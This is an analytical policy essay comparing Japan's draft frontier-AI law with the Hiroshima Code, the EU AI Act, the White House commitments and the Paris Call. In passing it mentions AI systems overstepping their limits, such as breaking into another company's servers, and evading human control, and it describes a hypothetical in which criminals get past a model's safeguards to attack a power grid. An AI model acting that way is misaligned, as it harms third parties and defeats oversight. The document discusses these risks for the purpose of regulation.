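The law would cover providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and is used to a certain extent by people in Japan. Foreign services that meet both conditions would be covered "as a matter of course". The group would consider exempting specialised systems that pose little risk by design, and is wary of placing the same duties on firms that only build someone else's model into their products. The group set no numerical threshold for capability. In the first meeting, a member objected to relying on computing power, the measure that the EU and California use, because developers will need less of it over time to reach the same capability.

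The group gave several reasons for turning to law. Since the start of 2026, concern had grown about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI. The EU and California had already placed duties on developers. Some companies had also not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16.

This last reason most weakens the case for soft law because it comes from Japan's own experience. The group named neither the companies nor the inquiries, so outsiders can't judge how serious the refusals were or whether any leading developer refused. But the government evidently took the problem seriously. ITHome's *Japan considers penalties for frontier AI going out of control* (2026), a Chinese report based on Kyodo news agency coverage, describes the aim as being able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk.

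On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. According to Jiji, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

ITHome's *Japan plans to revise its AI law* (2026), citing Kyodo, reports that the safety duty would require providers to make their systems refuse questions about matters such as cyberattack methods or producing biological weapons. Providers would also have to prevent an AI from overstepping its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers. People and firms that only use AI would face no penalties.

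The size of the penalties is uncertain. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. He also says the government could inspect companies' premises and publicly name those that disobey. The Jiji and Kyodo accounts contain none of these figures. If he is right, the prison terms and publicity would probably deter more than the fines, which are small for a leading AI developer.

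### How much of the soft-law case survives

Most of Japan's voluntary approach remains, at least for most AI. The working group considers it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, or to cover all AI risks in a single law, and sees no need to change the national policy of promoting AI. The ministries are still revising their voluntary guidelines for business. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) reports that an update due in March 2027 will cover AI agents and robots, including how to limit what they may do and how to stop them when something goes wrong.

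The group also still shares the concerns about speed and duplication. It has left the capability threshold open to address the first and promised to align Japan's rules with those of other countries to address the second. Japan could stay aligned with its partners by relying on guidelines when few governments had binding rules for frontier AI, but the EU and California now have such rules, so alignment has become a reason to legislate.

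The group no longer assumes that companies will cooperate without compulsion when the potential harm is greatest. Even in those cases, it keeps cooperation as the first step, since a provider that answers questions and follows recommendations need never face a penalty. A company that already does this might notice little difference. But it would have a legal duty to make its system safe, which neither the Code nor the present Act imposes, and officials would no longer depend on its goodwill for information.

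Two gaps could limit the effect of the duties. First, they fall on companies that provide AI services, so they seem not to cover a powerful model that its developer uses only internally, even though a member raised the lack of rules for development and testing at the first meeting. Second, the duties may be hard to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download. Officials can deal with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through their operations in Japan, but the developer of a downloadable model may be unknown, and Japan may have nobody to send an order to. Members raised this problem in October, and the group has not yet published an answer.

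## The case for binding rules and how EU law differs

Japan's working group turned to law partly because some companies had not cooperated when the government asked them questions. Critics of the Code expect this problem wherever rules are voluntary. They also object that nobody checks what companies say, that people harmed by AI get no remedy, and that governments can use a code as a reason to put off legislation. The EU AI Act binds companies that would not volunteer and lets officials check their claims, but it does little more than the Code for people harmed by AI.

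### What the critics object to

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, supports the Hiroshima process and belongs to the Partners' Community, a group of companies and organisations that assists the Friends Group. In June 2025 its president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, sent the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, a statement welcoming the first company reports as a meaningful step towards accountability. But they wrote that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and asked the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, they wanted bans on AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down any system that evades human control, neither of which is in the Code.

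A voluntary rule mainly affects companies that are willing to follow it. The absence of Meta and xAI from the Hiroshima reports doesn't prove that their models are less safe, but the Reporting Framework gives outsiders no way to find out.

Even when a company reports, nobody evaluates its answers. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, published by Tech Policy Press, Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) object that a company can qualify for the HAIP brand even if its facts are wrong or its practices are poor. They suggest that governments make reporting compulsory, by statute or as a condition of public contracts and funding. They also propose a council, with members from several kinds of organisation, to assess the reports, publish the best practices it finds and recommend improvements.

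Governments could set up such a council without requiring companies to report. This would be cheap and would give strong practices more credit than weak ones. But it has the same drawback as the scores that companies resisted in Tokyo, since a company could respond to a bad assessment by not filing the following year.

People harmed by an AI system can't sue anyone for breaching the Code, and the EU AI Act gives them no right to compensation either. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool because of her ethnicity would have to rely on discrimination law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) note in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they apply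 only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination.

It is harder to show that codes delay legislation. Canada presented its own voluntary code in 2023 as a stopgap until a specific bill became law. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, but the code remained in place. By June 2025, Canada's AI minister was saying that the country would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation on its own, da Mota and colleagues report. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

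There is no evidence that the Hiroshima Code caused the delay in either country. The EU finished its law after endorsing the Code, and Japan, the Code's main sponsor, is now drafting legal duties. A code probably gives an excuse to governments that were already reluctant to legislate, but does not stop those that want to.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The best evidence on whether companies follow voluntary rules comes from the White House commitments, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on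 every question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% or 23%. The study gives both figures, apparently because it scores Palantir zero in one place and gives it full marks in another. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties, was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which also helps them market their products.

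These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which may differ from compliance itself. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company might guard its model weights well but not disclose how for security reasons. But the scoring was sometimes generous, with companies that make no images or audio receiving full marks on watermarking.

Much of this carries over to the Code, which covers model weights under action 6 and bounties under action 2. The companies made their promises to the White House publicly and by name, but nobody signed the Code. There is little reason to expect the companies to follow it more closely. The scores also support the complaint that voluntary rules work only on companies willing to follow them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

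But the study's data end just before the Reporting Framework opened. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor what companies did, and recommended regular reports that outsiders could verify. The G7 now has the reports, but not the verification. Wang and colleagues found that promises alone leave large gaps in what the public can know, but they can't establish that a binding law would fill those gaps, because nobody scored the same companies under one. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

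### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models separately from particular uses of AI. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, must keep technical documentation, give those companies the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

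Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take about 12 days at full speed to do that many. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

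A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including through adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

These duties resemble actions 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the Hiroshima Code, but EU officials can enforce them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

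The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal to report under the Hiroshima Code has no further consequences, but under EU law the company still has the same duties as its competitors and can face the same fines.

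The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine their developers only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use that power. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses such as AI in hiring and credit scoring. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but under the proposal they could start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission didn't propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

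### One cyber attack under both sets of rules

Suppose criminals use a leading AI model to break into a Spanish electricity company and shut down part of the grid. The model is above the EU's computing threshold, and on a Monday its developer discovers from its logs that the attackers used the model.

| | Hiroshima Code | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Should test for offensive cyber capabilities and reduce the risk | Must evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
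| After the attack | Should record the incident, fix what it can and share information "as appropriate" | Must report the incident and possible corrective measures to the AI Office |
| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay"; as little as two days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compensation for victims | None | None |

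Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer could choose when to notify the Spanish government, or not notify it at all. The most the OECD could do in response is remove the company from its brand page, if the company was listed there.

If the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have until Wednesday to send its first report. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that hasn't signed must meet only the vaguer legal standard of reporting "without undue delay", but the Commission could reasonably compare its conduct with that of signatories.

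The word "irreversible" leaves a loophole. If engineers restore the power after six hours, the developer could argue that the two-day deadline never applied. It would still have to report within ten days if someone died because of the outage, or within 15 days if the attack seriously harmed people's health or property. If nobody was hurt and nothing was badly damaged, it might not have to report on any of these grounds. Google's suggestion that Japan require reports only for serious harm would create a similar gap.

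The attack alone wouldn't expose the developer to a fine. A developer that had tested its model properly, taken reasonable precautions and reported on time would have met its duties, even though criminals got past its safeguards. If it had skipped the tests or hidden the incident, it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. None of this money would go to the electricity company or its customers.

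### Cost, delay and rules that age

Binding rules cost companies money even when nothing goes wrong, because companies have to document their work and pay lawyers to check that the documentation is sufficient. The EU limits this cost by reserving its heaviest duties for models that few companies can afford to train, and companies can reuse much of the documentation in their reports to the OECD. Cost is therefore a better argument against broad duties for every AI company than against duties for a few frontier developers.

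The objection about delay is stronger. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. Its original proposal had no specific rules for such models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The G7 produced the Code in a little over five months. Because the field moves so quickly, this difference is a good reason to adopt a voluntary code first, but it doesn't justify relying on one alone.

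Rules can also be out of date by the time they apply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. The EU's threshold counts the computing power used to build a model, so it could miss a capable model that needed little computing power to train and does much of its computing when people use it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate individual models, which should help if it acts quickly enough.

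Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Reporting duties are a sensible response because they help governments collect the evidence they lack and, if mistaken, do less damage than a ban.

Binding rules are also not always more durable than voluntary ones. The 2023 US executive order on AI placed mandatory duties on developers, and the next administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary White House commitments remained in place. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, but the EU has also been reconsidering the timetable of its own law.

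When the Commission welcomed the G7 texts in October 2023, it described them as complementing, at international level, the binding rules that EU lawmakers were then finalising. This view is persuasive for the EU, where the law sets the minimum and the Code helps spread similar expectations to countries that EU law can't reach. A country without such a law, however, has no binding rules for the Code to complement.

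### What the G7 has done since

The G7 has not moved towards binding rules as a group. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" that focused mostly on economic growth and helping small firms adopt AI. Shamir and Khullar criticised the leaders for largely leaving out the governance of the most advanced models, but called for closer coordination rather than binding law. In December the G7's digital ministers praised the Reporting Framework for providing transparency through "voluntary actions by AI providers".

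The risks of advanced AI returned to the G7 agenda in 2026, under France's presidency. At the Evian summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, but no binding commitments emerged (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

G7 digital ministers, including those of the United States, met online on 20 October to discuss frontier AI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2026) summarises the chair's statement, which names the risks of cyber attacks, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release, and the statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. But the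 statement relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and on existing bodies and schemes, including the Reporting Framework. It presents a special high-level group to coordinate the G7's work only as an option.

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration signed by governments and companies.

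Signatories of the Paris Call promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Hiroshima Code contains no such shutdown commitment, and Japan's draft duties do not seem to cover models that a company uses only internally. Unlike the Code, the Paris Call also has named signatories, so critics can hold particular companies to their promises.

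Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate", and the signatories agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

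Canada and France were the only G7 countries among the six states first listed as signatories of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration stayed open to others, and the Dutch government's version a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy and the United States are on neither list, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Three of the largest American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the declaration, but Google and Meta did not.
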